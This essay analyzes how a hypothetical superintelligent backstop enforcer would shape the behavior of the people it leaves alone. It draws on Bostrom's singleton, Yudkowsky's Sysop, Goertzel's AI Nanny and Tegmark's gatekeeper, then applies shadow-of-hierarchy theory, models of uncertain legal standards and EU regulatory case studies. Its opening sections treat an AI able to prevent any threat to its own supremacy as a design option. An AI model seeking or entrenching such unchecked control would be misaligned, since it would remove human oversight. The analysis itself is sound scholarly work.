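# The Shadow of Hierarchy: How a Last-Resort Global Enforcer Would Influence Those It Leaves Alone

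## What a backstop enforcer is and how it could influence people without acting

A backstop enforcer is an authority that no one can resist but that steps in only when others cross, or are about to cross, a small set of limits. Governments, firms and individuals decide everything within those limits. Writers on artificial intelligence have described enforcers of roughly this kind since at least 2001, usually giving the role to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The idea appeals because a world with one reliable guard against catastrophe could otherwise go on governing itself. It is less clear that it would, because people adjust their conduct to a power that might step in, even if it seldom does.

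In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton need not look like a state. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent one could make itself "virtually undetectable" in its inhabitants' daily dealings and merely enforce certain background conditions, such as security.

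Bostrom does not discuss what the inhabitants would know about the enforcer. Even if they could not detect it in daily life, people who had built it or had watched it stop someone would know it was there. Presumably they would still know this when they drew up budgets, chose research topics and wrote constitutions, so the enforcer could influence many of those decisions without intervening in any of them.

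### Four designs

Bostrom's definition of a singleton implies one prohibition, that nobody may threaten it, and he lists no others. He imagines that it could leave a great variety of independent agents to pursue their own goals, much as they do in a liberal democracy. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a wiki entry on a forum about AI and rationality, likewise describes diverse forms of organization within strict limits, but adds that people could no longer choose between ruling systems. Bostrom also warns against assuming that a singleton would share the habits of large bureaucracies, such as micromanaging and expanding their own powers, but this warning doesn't cover how everyone else would behave.

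In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, had already worked out a more concrete version, which he called the Sysop, after the system operator who runs a shared computer. He pictured a solar system full of minds running on computers, in separate communities under separate superintelligences, and saw two ways for it to go wrong. If attack is stronger than defense, one aggressor eventually absorbs the rest, and if defense is stronger, a ruler can torture trillions of minds without outsiders being able to intervene. The Sysop, a single operating system underneath all the communities, would prevent both by stopping anyone from absorbing other people by force or from creating and abusing another sentient being, even on a home computer. Communities could otherwise run their own systems on top of it, and people who preferred to stay biological could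 keep the Earth, where Yudkowsky hoped the Sysop's presence would be "utterly unobtrusive".

He also considered people who would hate the arrangement. For them, the Sysop could become transparent. A man could do anything he liked with the matter he controlled, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at his neighbor's house, he would get an error message. The Sysop would block the act without punishing the attempt, which ought to make it less frightening than a police force.

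The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed something cruder and temporary. The "AI Nanny" in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes, and would have worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would block technologies that threatened its ability to achieve its goals, avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would do more than a pure backstop, since it would also help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), includes the possibility of a Nanny that holds off dramatically superhuman AI forever.

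The "gatekeeper", one of twelve scenarios in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, has the narrowest mandate. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes it as interfering as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another superintelligence. Robots slightly less intelligent than humans abound and people merge with machines, but technological progress stops for good. Even a single prohibition, perfectly observed, can therefore mean giving up a great deal. Tegmark's "protector god", by contrast, intervenes to make people happy in ways that preserve their feeling of control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. People do not adjust to a power they do not believe in, so a hidden enforcer would have little influence on those it leaves alone. It would also deter hardly anyone, and would have to stop every violation itself.

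### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for the influence an authority has because others expect it might intervene, whether or not it does. *ガバナンス・ネットワークと｢ヒエラルキーの影｣* (Kazama 風間, 2021), a Japanese survey of the concept and its critics, credits the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf with introducing the phrase in 1993 and developing it in a 1997 book. The idea came from a study of the German federal ministries that Scharpf and Renate Mayntz carried out in the 1970s. Ministers had the formal power to settle disputes between departments by command, but in practice the departments bargained with one another. A ministry that sent every dispute to the top would not have produced workable policy.

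The departments knew the minister's political preferences and sent up technical advice, so each had a good idea whom the minister would back if their talks failed. Each also knew that it could take only a few disputes to the minister. Scharpf compared the minister's unused authority to a "fleet in being", a navy that avoids battle but affects the enemy's plans by continuing to exist. Under that pressure, departments reached agreement more easily than free negotiators would have, and their agreements came close to what the minister would have ordered.

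Scharpf welcomed this because superiors who try to direct everything lack the necessary information, and some abuse their power. In *Games Real Actors Could Play*, Scharpf (1994) argued that negotiation inside an existing structure explains coordination that markets and commands cannot. His 1993 German paper, *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen*, argues that such structures create more room for joint gains and restrain the parties from harming others.

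This result is more awkward for the negotiators' autonomy. If departments left to themselves produce roughly what the minister would have ordered, their autonomy is to that extent nominal, because they have the formal right to decide but choose what they expect someone stronger to want. (The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole make a related distinction between formal and real authority.) Few people would object to this in a ministry, where departments are supposed to serve the minister, but states and firms are not supposed to serve an enforcer that has only a handful of rules.

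Scharpf extended the idea from ministries to society at large, where a government may let an industry regulate itself while holding a law in reserve. Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008), in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, add that the shadow can consist of inducements as well as threats, and that a firm's response to a threat depends on how likely legislators are to act and what they would do. Börzel (2007), in *European Governance*, traces the influence to the right of whoever stands above a negotiation to change its rules or correct its outcome. The negotiators adjust their behavior with that right in mind.

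The concept has critics, including Kazama, who doubts that a state too weak to govern complex societies by command can govern them by hinting at commands. He also reports a dilemma that Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse posed in 2010. A state strong enough to cast the shadow could provide the public good itself, so private actors have little reason to help, but a weak state casts no shadow. Annette Töller, writing about the pharmaceutical industry in 2017, argued that governments turn to voluntary agreements because they lack the capacity to regulate, and that the effective pressure comes from consumers and campaigners.

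Most of this criticism concerns authorities whose threats are doubtful. An enforcer that nobody can resist does not have that weakness, so the theory should fit it better than it fits any government. But Töller's alternative explanation still applies, because people who behave well under a threat may be doing so for other reasons.

### Influence without a record

Scharpf's concept rests on an older one, the rule of anticipated reactions, which Carl Friedrich, a German-born political scientist at Harvard, set out in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937). People who need another's approval work out what the other will accept and act on it before anyone gives an order. A cabinet that expects parliament to reject a bill does not introduce it, so parliament's influence over the bill does not show up in any vote.

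Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz took this idea further in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), arguing that power also works by keeping issues from coming up. They were responding to colleagues, above all Robert Dahl, who studied power by looking at actual decisions and asking who got their way. Their example is a professor who resolves in his office to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but sits silent when the moment comes, so the minutes record neither a proposal nor a defeat.

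Silence may mean contentment, and critics of Bachrach and Baratz asked how anyone could study events that did not happen. Matthew Crenson did so in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighboring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago adopted air pollution controls in 1949, while Gary, where a single company, U.S. Steel, dominated the economy, waited until 1962. In Crenson's account, the company had hardly needed to campaign because its reputation for power kept people from raising the issue.

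A backstop enforcer's records would have the same gap, which is easier to explain with some notation. Let *w* be how far an actor would go in some dangerous direction without an enforcer, and let *x* be how far it actually goes. Let *b* be the enforcement boundary, which separates conduct the enforcer tolerates from conduct it stops or punishes. The enforcer acts only if *x* exceeds *b*.

Suppose the limit *b* is 80 units of some hazardous experiment, and three laboratories stay within it, so the enforcer has no action to record. The first would have run 100 units but stops at 80, as the enforcer intended. The second also wanted to run 100 but stops at 50, giving up 20 units that the enforcer meant to prevent and 30 that it would have allowed. The third never wanted to run more than 50, so the limit has not changed its behavior.

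Wanted deterrence is the part of *w* that lies above *b*. Overcompliance is giving up conduct that the enforcer permits, or would permit, to stay clear of the boundary, and its size is the smaller of *w* and *b*, minus *x*. Lawyers call the loss a chilling effect when people abandon lawful or valuable activity because they fear enforcement, error or observation. An observer cannot tell from an empty log whether everyone obeys the enforcer precisely, whether it has frightened a whole field into silence, or whether it has made no difference. The observer also needs some evidence of *w*, such as the behavior of similar actors outside the authority's reach, conduct before the threat appeared or after it lifted, or private papers in which people explain why they held back.

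Actors can also err in the opposite direction through moral hazard, which means taking more risk, or less care, because someone else will bear or prevent the worst outcome. (Héritier and Lehmkuhl use the term differently, for the risk that an authority loses control over those it delegates to.) Yudkowsky's error message could easily encourage moral hazard, since an experimenter who trusts the system to refuse the fatal step has less reason to watch for it himself.

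### Three tests of substantive autonomy

Substantive autonomy is the ability to make and act on decisions within the stated limits without tailoring them to what a stronger actor is expected to want. The tests of distance, contestability and spread help distinguish it from nominal autonomy.

Distance is how far conduct stops short of the real boundary. A driver who keeps slightly under the speed limit loses a little freedom but still controls her own driving. A laboratory that leaves its field because one kind of experiment is forbidden loses most of the freedom the limit was supposed to leave it. Distance can often be measured only roughly, because only the stronger party knows where the boundary lies, and sometimes it has not decided.

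Contestability covers whether actors can learn the boundary before they act and whether they can challenge it. Much depends on how the prohibition is worded. A bright-line rule is fixed in advance, so anyone can tell whether an act breaks it. A standard is a prohibition in general terms, such as "unreasonable risk", and its exact meaning is settled only when someone applies it. A safe harbor guarantees that conduct meeting stated conditions will not face enforcement.

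The four designs rely on standards more than their brevity suggests. Even a ban on second superintelligences, which sounds like a bright line, would require a company to judge whether its next model would be one. Goertzel's Nanny would have to judge which technologies threaten its goals, and what most of humanity would oppose if they knew about it. Goertzel does let people argue with the Nanny, which must stay open-minded when thoughtful humans suggest that it has misread its goals. Bostrom allows that the inhabitants or their representatives might decide what a singleton does. The Sysop's error message helps in a different way, because people can find the boundary by trying an act and seeing whether it fails. That would be reckless under an authority that punishes.

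Spread is the extent to which people also limit themselves on matters outside the enforcer's mandate. A company that cancels a project because it might produce a superintelligence is following the gatekeeper's one rule, perhaps too cautiously. Spread occurs when a parliament considers what the gatekeeper would think of a tax bill, which the rule doesn't cover. The German departments had good reason to study their minister's general preferences, since the minister could overrule them on almost anything. A narrow mandate removes that reason only if people believe it will stay narrow. If nobody can resist the enforcer, people depend on its restraint to keep the mandate narrow, and the philosopher Philip Pettit calls such dependence domination even if the enforcer never interferes. Bostrom's definition suggests that spread might begin with criticism of the enforcer, because an agency able to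 prevent any threat to its own supremacy gives people reason to wonder whether criticism counts as one.

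## Why an uncertain boundary makes people hold back too much, or too little

In the earlier example, the laboratory that stopped at 50 units when the limit was 80 probably did not know where the limit was. Legal economists have studied this situation since the 1980s, because much of the law consists of standards rather than bright-line rules. Their models explain why the laboratory was cautious and when doubt about a boundary makes people bolder instead.

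### Temptation and fear

In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) describe an actor who chooses an amount *x* of some activity. The activity brings the actor a benefit B(x) and causes other people a loss L(x). One of their examples is a railroad whose sparks can set fire to neighboring fields. If the railroad runs more trains, or spends less on spark arresters, it earns more and the farmers face more risk.

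Each extra step benefits the railroad a little less than the last one and harms the farmers a little more. At some level, x*, the added benefit equals the added harm, and total benefit minus total harm is largest. In symbols, B′(x*) = L′(x*), where the prime mark means the rate at which a quantity rises with *x*.

Now suppose a court enforces a limit. A railroad within the limit pays nothing, while one beyond it pays for all the harm it causes, L(x). If the limit is x* and the railroad knows this, it goes exactly that far. Stopping earlier would sacrifice profit without saving anything in damages, and going any further would cost more in damages than it earned.

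The difficulty begins when the railroad learns the limit only after it has acted. Beforehand it has just a rough idea of where a judge might draw the line. Let F(x) be the chance that the line turns out to lie below *x*, which is also the chance that the railroad has to pay. Its expected profit is then

B(x) − F(x)L(x).

To find out whether x* is still the best choice, imagine the railroad taking one small step beyond it. Its expected profit changes at the rate

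[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*).

The term in square brackets represents the temptation to go too far. At x*, one more step earns the railroad as much as the harm it adds, but the railroad expects to pay for only a fraction F of that harm and keeps the rest of the gain. If this were the only effect, doubt would always lead people to go too far, for the same reason that theft is more profitable when the police catch few thieves.

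The part after the minus sign is a fear. The step also raises the chance of liability, by F′, and a liable railroad pays for everything, including the fires it would have caused at a perfectly lawful level of traffic. When the fear is larger than the temptation, the sum is negative. The railroad then loses money by going further and gains by cutting back, so it overcomplies. When the sum is positive, it undercomplies. (Calfee and Craswell measure both from x*, the best level for society. The earlier definition of overcompliance measured from the enforcer's actual boundary, which comes to the same thing if the enforcer puts the boundary at x*.)

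### A little doubt and a lot of doubt

To see how the balance can tip, let B = 10x − x²/2 and L = x²/2. Without enforcement, the actor would choose 10, where more activity stops increasing B. The rates B′ = 10 − x and L′ = x are equal at 5, so x* = 5. Suppose the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 5 − *d* and 5 + *d*, so it is centered on x* and *d* measures the uncertainty.

At 5, the chance of liability is one half and the temptation is 2.5, whatever the value of *d*. The fear is 6.25 divided by *d*, so the two forces cancel when *d* = 2.5. If the limit lies between 4 and 6 (*d* = 1), the fear is 6.25 and the actor retreats to about 4.38. If the limit lies between 1 and 9 (*d* = 4), the fear drops to about 1.56 and the actor advances to about 5.33.

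Wide doubt about the limit emboldens people here because, when the line could be almost anywhere, cutting back by one step hardly changes the odds of having crossed it. The doubt still lowers the actor's expected profit, which is 37.5 when it knows the limit, about 32.4 when d = 1 and about 31.4 when d = 4. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, found such losses wherever larger violations bring a higher chance of enforcement or a heavier sanction. Doubt that comes only from changes in the enforcer's resources did not have this effect.

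The actor holds back most when its doubt about the boundary is quite modest. As *d* rises from zero, the actor at first stays at the very bottom of the uncertain band, and its activity falls to about 4.23 at a *d* of roughly 0.77, then starts to rise. Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, found a similar curve in a laboratory experiment that varied how unpredictable the limit was. Participants overcomplied when the limit varied a little and undercomplied when it varied a lot. Even minimal variation made individual choices erratic, which the model does not predict. In a survey of the theory, Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, judged that people generally take too much care unless those who decide cases hold very different views.

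Whether people hold back too much depends largely on the penalty for a tiny violation. The railroad fears crossing the line only because its liability would jump from nothing to L(x). Schwartz reports an objection from two legal scholars, Kahan and Grady, who argue that courts often don't impose such a jump. Suppose a cricket club builds a ten-foot fence, which is the best height, and a court wrongly demands eleven. If the club is liable only for balls that an eleven-foot fence would have stopped, it compares the cost of the extra foot with the harm it would prevent. Since ten feet was the best height, the extra foot isn't worth building, and the club doesn't overcomply even if it knows the court will rule against it.

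Calfee and Craswell reach the same result for a rule under which violators pay only for the excess harm. The formula then includes the temptation but not the fear, so actors can only undercomply. In the example, they would choose about 5.58 when d = 1 and 6.10 when d = 4. Schwartz thinks courts probably use the excess-only rule where they can tell which injuries proper care would have prevented, as with the fence, and make violators pay for all the harm where they can't, as with a speeding car. Similarly, a backstop enforcer whose response starts gently at the boundary gives people little reason to stay far away from it.

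### A severe sanction that does not depend on the harm

An enforcer that guards against catastrophe is unlikely to rely on damages, because nobody could pay them afterwards and they might not deter enough. In an appendix, Calfee and Craswell use their model to show that people who pay for the accidents they cause are most likely to undercomply when the best level of risk is close to zero, because expected harm at that level is small and they have little to fear from liability. An enforcer worried about engineered plagues would want risk close to zero, so it would presumably threaten something drastic instead.

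If a fixed sanction K replaces damages and applies to anyone who crosses the limit, however slightly, each extra unit of activity inside the uncertain band adds K/(2d) to the expected penalty. With the limit between 4 and 6 and a sanction below 18, the actor ignores the limit, chooses 10 and accepts the sanction, because 50 − K is more than the 32 it could get by staying at 4. Once K passes 18, the actor drops straight to 4, the bottom of the band, so no fixed sanction makes it choose 5.

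With the limit somewhere between 1 and 9, a sanction of 40 happens to make the actor choose the best level, 5. A sanction of 72 or more drives the actor down to 1, where benefit minus harm is only 9, compared with 25 at the best level.

| Where the limit may lie | Violators pay for all harm | Violators pay for excess harm | Violators pay a fixed 72 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
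| Between 4 and 6 | 4.38 | 5.58 | 4 |
| Between 1 and 9 | 5.33 | 6.10 | 1 |

When an actor faces damages, growing doubt about the limit eventually makes it less restrained. A severe fixed sanction instead makes it behave as if the strictest limit it can imagine were the real one, so each extra unit of doubt reduces its activity by one unit.

The usual advice on penalties does not help much. Economists often recommend dividing the harm by the chance of punishment, so that a violator with an even chance of escaping faces a penalty of twice the harm. In the example this gives a fixed sanction of 25 in both cases, which pushes the actor down to 4 when the band is narrow and leaves it at almost 7 when the band is wide. Calfee and Craswell would instead divide the harm from one more step by the amount that step raises the chance of punishment, which gives 40 for the wide band. Even this fails for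 the narrow band, where it gives a sanction of 10 and the actor would ignore the limit. Craswell (1999) later found in *Deterrence and Damages* that the right constant fine could be higher or lower than the usual formula suggests. An enforcer that only wants to stop anyone crossing the line has no reason to look for the right figure, because a sanction of 72 serves that aim better than one of 40.

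The enforcer could instead announce a looser limit than it wants. If a severe enforcer moved the narrow band up by one, to between 5 and 7, the frightened actor would settle at 5. Calfee and Craswell show that loosening the stated standard generally reduces overcompliance, though they caution that little is known about how a change in wording affects what courts do. Stating the limit precisely would remove the problem in this model, but it has drawbacks, which are covered in the later discussion of rules and safe harbors.

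There is also a case for leaving some doubt. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, point out that people differ in how hard it is for them to be careful. A single, clear standard makes a wide range of them take the same level of care, which is too much for some and too little for others. If the line is blurred, each person's incentives change smoothly with conduct, so those who find it easy to be careful take more care. But Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci study violators who pay for the accidents they cause. A crushing fixed sanction would undo much of this advantage, because people would all move to the bottom of the band, even if they differed greatly in how hard they found it to be careful.

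### Harmless acts that look like harmful ones

Even a perfectly clear limit can cause trouble if the enforcer sometimes misjudges what people have done. Louis Kaplow, a legal economist at Harvard, modeled this case in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (2011). In his model, some people can commit a harmful act, and others can do something benign that resembles it. For example, a shop's promotional prices can look like an attempt to ruin a competitor, and an honest sale of shares can look fraudulent after the price falls.

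Each person makes a yes-or-no decision. Somebody considering the benign act goes ahead only if its benefit exceeds

(chance of scrutiny) × (chance of wrongful sanction) × (sanction).

Suppose the enforcer examines every act, wrongly punishes one harmless act in 10,000, and imposes a sanction equivalent to a loss of 1,000,000. Each harmless act then carries an expected loss of 100, so people give up any that are worth less than 100 to them. That error rate would be excellent for most courts, yet it is enough to eliminate a whole class of small experiments, favors and minor business ventures if the enforcer could mistake them for what it forbids. Kaplow's model predicts little effect on acts that nobody would confuse with forbidden ones.

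Craswell and Calfee's railroad could make itself safer by running fewer trains, while Kaplow's innocent person can avoid the risk only by giving up the act altogether.

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, explains how strong the evidence should be before an enforcer punishes. If the enforcer accepts slightly weaker evidence, it punishes more of the guilty and more of the innocent, so it deters some harmful acts and chills some benign ones. In his example, the expected sanction for a harmful act rises from 100 to 110. This stops people who would have gained about 105 from an act that does 300 of harm to others, so society gains roughly 195 for each act deterred. The expected sanction for a benign act also rises, from 10 to 12, and society loses about 11 for each act that people abandon.

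On these figures the change is worthwhile as long as it chills fewer than about 18 benign acts for every harmful one it deters. Let n_H be the number of harmful acts that the change deters and n_B the number of benign acts it chills, while v_H and v_B are the benefits of those acts to the people who give them up and *h* is the harm to others. At the optimum the gains and losses balance:

n_H(h − v_H) = n_B v_B.

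The enforcer therefore has to know how many people are close to changing their minds, as well as how likely each defendant is to be guilty. The ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not" leaves out most of this.

A backstop enforcer would exist to stop enormous harms, and in Kaplow's formula a larger *h* justifies acting on weaker evidence. If the harm in his example were 300 million instead of 300, the same reasoning would justify losing about 27 million benign acts, each worth 11, to prevent one harmful act. Someone who cares only about total welfare may find this reasonable, but it would leave very little of the autonomy that the narrow mandate was supposed to preserve, at least in fields where harmless work resembles the forbidden kind.

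*On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow 2012) finds that an enforcer can reduce the chill without weakening deterrence by raising the sanction and demanding stronger evidence at the same time. This works because stronger evidence screens out the innocent faster than the guilty. In the example above, a sanction of 10 million would do less damage than one of 1 million if the stricter standard cut the error rate to below one in 100,000. Severity is harmful in the railroad model because the sanction rises while the doubt stays the same.

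Two of his other results help in judging such an enforcer from outside. When enforcement works by patrols and monitoring, the best policy leaves some harmful acts undeterred even if enforcement is free, because stopping the last of them would deter too many harmless acts. An enforcer that insists on no violations at all is therefore too strict. Requiring stronger evidence before punishing can also increase the number of innocent people who are punished, because more of them dare to act and so come to the enforcer's attention. A low count of wrongful punishments is therefore poor evidence that an enforcer is accurate.

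### Risk, beliefs and politics

Both models assume that people are neutral about risk, so that a one-in-10,000 chance of losing a million feels the same as a certain loss of 100. Few people would treat the closure of their company or a prison sentence this way. Calfee and Craswell show in another appendix that dislike of risk strengthens the incentive to overcomply when violators pay for all harm. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) add that people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so wrongful punishment influences behavior more than wrongful acquittal does. But they conclude from this that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence. When people can only obey or violate, the risk of being punished either way gives them less reason to obey, whereas innocent people in Kaplow's model can also do nothing.

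The models also assume that people know the relevant probabilities. A railroad can ask its lawyers how judges have ruled in the past. But a backstop enforcer that works well will have punished hardly anyone, so people would have few rulings from which to estimate F and would have to guess. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci argue that they would reasonably guess from their own circumstances. Someone who finds precautions easy will suppose that most people do, and will expect a strict standard. The careful would then hold back further, while the careless would feel reassured. This is convenient if the careful really can take precautions easily, but dangerous if the careless are working on something lethal.

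Both models leave out politics. The enforcer follows a fixed policy, and nobody can lobby it, bargain with it or embarrass it. Real enforcers' willingness to act depends on what they are asked to do. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015), a laboratory study, started from a model in which higher fines can make punishers less willing to punish when the law is unclear, which offsets some of the fines' deterrent effect. Enforcers also have purposes of their own. Kaplow notes that strict standards of proof make it harder for police and prosecutors to pursue a regime's political opponents, but his formula does not account for citizens who expect them to try. Neither model can represent spread from one activity to another, because each includes only one activity for people to worry about and an enforcer concerned only with that activity.

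## European industries under threat of legislation

Calfee and Craswell's railroad treats the law as fixed. An industry threatened with a new law can offer to change its conduct if legislators leave it alone, and it can also try to stop the law. Much of the research on the shadow of hierarchy is about industries in this position in the European Union, where the European Commission proposes laws but usually needs the approval of the European Parliament and of the member governments, meeting in the Council.

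### Plastic and paper

Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied voluntary recycling agreements by Europe's paper makers and its producers of PVC, a plastic used in pipes and window frames. They asked whether industries need the threat of government action to make such agreements, and whether they need it to keep them. The European Commission could not have solved the technical problems of recycling without the firms' expertise.

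The PVC industry faced the threat of a new law, and the paper industry faced a tightening of existing law. Both averted legislation by promising to regulate themselves, although the threat was not especially convincing. Héritier and Lehmkuhl report that the Commission's environment department wanted a law while its enterprise department preferred self-regulation, and that this split made the threat less credible.

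Comparing the two industries helps answer Annette Töller's objection that the real pressure behind voluntary agreements comes from consumers and campaigners. Campaigns by environmental groups mattered in the PVC case but not in the paper case, yet the paper makers also made commitments. Both industries had been threatened with legislation, so the threat is the better explanation, although two cases are limited evidence. In the PVC case the threat and the campaigns coincided, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

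Once the industries had made their promises, the pressure eased. The Commission did not monitor them strictly, penalize failures or give the agreements official recognition. Self-regulation achieved little in the PVC industry. It worked better in the paper industry, which had strong commercial reasons to recycle. The paper makers would probably have recycled without a threat by this stage, so their good record is poor evidence that the threat was still working. The PVC makers' record suggests that a threat can lead an industry to make promises but fade before the industry has to keep them.

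### The chance of a law

The legal scholar Guy Halfteck's *Legislative Threats* (2006) offers a way to understand why this happens. It uses game theory and ten American case studies to examine how legislators change conduct without legislating. A legislative threat implies a promise not to legislate if firms comply. Firms can't be certain that legislators will carry out the threat or keep the promise, so they have to weigh the probability of each.

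A simple inequality shows what they are weighing. Let *L* be what the law would cost an industry and *c* the cost of regulating itself. Let p₀ be the chance of a law if the industry refuses to change and p₁ the chance if it complies. Self-regulation is worthwhile when

(p₀ − p₁)L > c.

Suppose the law would cost the industry 100 million euros and self-regulation 20 million. If refusal carries a 35 percent chance of legislation and compliance reduces this to 10 percent, self-regulation saves an expected 25 million. That is more than it costs, so the industry goes ahead, even though the law would probably never have passed. A few years later, legislators have turned to other matters. The chance of a law is now 15 percent if the industry breaks its promise and 5 percent if it keeps it, so keeping the promise saves only 10 million and still costs 20 million. An industry that cares only about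 money would let the promise lapse, much as the PVC makers' self-regulation faltered. If recycling pays for itself, as it more or less did for paper, the cost of self-regulation, *c*, is close to zero and the threat hardly matters.

The inequality also shows that a threat of legislation can fail because the law is too likely to pass. The industry's incentive to cooperate depends on how much its conduct changes the probability of legislation. If it expects a law whatever it does, p₀ and p₁ are nearly equal and it gains nothing by cooperating.

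Real industries have a further problem, because a law would apply to every firm, while each firm pays for its own restraint. A firm may therefore hope that its competitors will do enough to prevent legislation. *Governance with/out Government* (Börzel, 2010) notes that business associations can rarely punish members who cheat in this way. Without a government able to step in, the agreement may collapse even if every firm would prefer it to a law.

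Halfteck thinks legislative threats control behavior well but damage democracy. A legislator who lacks the votes to pass a law may get firms to obey by threatening one. The president cannot veto a threat, and courts have no statute to review. Halfteck concludes that the long-run harm outweighs the benefits, and would rather legislators pass laws with delayed implementation and expiry clauses. His argument also complicates the idea of a narrow mandate, since an authority may use threats to influence conduct it could not openly regulate.

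### Sectors where the threat mattered less

Héritier and Eckert's study appeared in a special issue that Héritier and Lehmkuhl edited on whether new forms of governance need the shadow of hierarchy. The energy sector fits the theory well. At the Florence Energy Forum, which brought regulators and companies together to work out rules for Europe's energy market, the Commission kept the threat of acting alone and used it to break deadlocks. It could use its powers over competition as well as energy. The forum produced workable technical guidelines but was less successful when a decision would enrich some participants at others' expense.

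The threat was weaker in the European social dialogue, in which employers and trade unions negotiate agreements on labor issues. The Commission could propose its own law if it was dissatisfied with the talks, or refuse to endorse the two sides' agreement. But these powers were of little practical use, because overriding the negotiators would have damaged the dialogue's credibility. Stijn Smismans, who wrote the case study, found that the dialogue depended heavily on the shadow of hierarchy and had come to resemble "not-too-effective governance in the absence of government".

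In securities regulation, the parties cooperated under little threat, and governments deliberately left the substance to a committee of independent national regulators. Decisions came faster than before, although the European Parliament insisted on an expiry date for the Commission's powers.

Competition policy fits the theory least. Here the Commission was the subordinate, and the member states were trying to rein it in. Lehmkuhl attributes the policy's effectiveness to the Commission's maneuvers against them. It issued non-binding guidelines, enlisted national authorities and courts to help with enforcement, and won support from the European courts. A clever subordinate with allies can evidently gain autonomy even while a stronger authority is watching.

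There are also fairly few cases like these. Börzel observed in 2007 that private self-regulation was common within the member states but rare at the European level, even though the EU's institutions cast a strong shadow of hierarchy there. The threat of a law is evidently not enough to make an industry organize itself.

### A threat that backfired

A dispute over shipping containers contradicted the theory entirely. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) reconstructed the dispute with the help of 18 interviews. The standard international container wastes space when filled with European pallets, so road, rail and water carriers had each developed their own designs. Moving freight from a truck to a train or barge often meant unloading and repacking it.

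In the mid-1990s, companies that combined rail and road transport began working on a common container design in a committee of CEN, the European standards body. By May 1997 they had a preliminary agreement. The new container would hold up to 33 pallets, compared with 25 in the comparable international one, and cranes could stack it and lift it from the top. In 2003 the European Commission proposed to recognize the design as an official European standard. Its use would be voluntary, but the Commission hinted at further laws that would reward companies for using it or penalize them for not doing so.

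The Commission never explained what it had in mind, even when people asked at an open forum. Strategic ambiguity means deliberately leaving others unsure whether or when one will intervene. In the railroad model, a little uncertainty about the limit makes people cautious. The transport firms instead began to imagine outcomes ranging from tax breaks for the new container to a ban on all others after a few years, and set out to influence the result.

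Road hauliers, coastal shippers and barge operators had ignored the committee while its work was voluntary. They joined once the standard might become compulsory, and the consensus collapsed. CEN never called a vote. Those who could not afford to take part in the technical committee lobbied politicians instead, which was cheaper. The European Barge Union, for example, argued that many barges could fit only three of the wider containers side by side instead of four, and would lose a quarter of their capacity.

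The Council dropped the proposal after one round of discussion. Parliament supported it at first, but deep-sea shippers persuaded it to narrow the container to fit their vessels, which meant it could not carry European pallets. Inside the Commission, officials who wanted to make each form of transport more efficient gained influence at the expense of those who wanted to move freight off the roads. The Commission withdrew the proposal in March 2008. It had also reinterpreted the existing size rules to permit a longer container that they were phasing out. Meyer (2013), in a later version of the study, observed that a threat to tighten the rules had set off a process that ended in relaxing them.

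Meyer believes that voluntary standards often succeed because a few like-minded firms write them without the rest of the industry. A credible threat gives the other firms a reason to take part. If carrying out the threat requires legislation, opponents can try to block it at each institution that has to approve it.

He also disputes the assumption that firms want to avoid laws. The combined transport companies might have welcomed one that forced their own design on competitors. For them, *L* in the inequality is negative, so the Commission's threat was closer to an offer. *Self-regulation, corruption, and competitiveness in extractive industries* (2025) supports him with more recent evidence from oil, gas and mining companies that voluntarily disclosed their payments to governments through the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative. These companies then campaigned for laws requiring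 everyone to disclose, and gained a lasting advantage when governments passed them. The PVC makers, by contrast, had regulated themselves to avoid legislation.

The container case is weaker evidence against the theory than Meyer suggests. Six years after the preliminary agreement, the industry still had not adopted the design, so the project might have failed anyway. The Commission had also gone further than a threat by sending a formal proposal to the Council and Parliament, which gave opponents their opportunity to block it. But the case shows that firms can respond to a credible threat by fighting over the rule, and that an authority may discover during the fight that it does not want the rule.

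### Doing without a strong state

Börzel and Risse (2010), in *Governance without a state*, argue that where governments are weak, other pressures can take the place of the shadow of hierarchy and lead firms to contribute to public goods. One is what Renate Mayntz and Fritz Scharpf called the "shadow of anarchy", the prospect that nobody will provide something a firm needs. Multinational companies in South Africa, for instance, invested heavily in the fight against HIV/AIDS. Börzel cautions that a company acting for this reason may treat only its employees and their families unless society presses it to extend the programs to the wider community.

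Börzel, Hönke and Thauer (2012), in *Does it Really Take the State?*, add that a multinational may fear for its brand, see a market for responsibly made products, or have to obey its home country's laws abroad. Home-country law is still a shadow of hierarchy, but from a more distant state. They find that the local state remains necessary when a firm has no reputation to protect or when a task is too complex for companies to manage alone. Even a weak state can do harm by drawing firms into arrangements that benefit only people close to the government.

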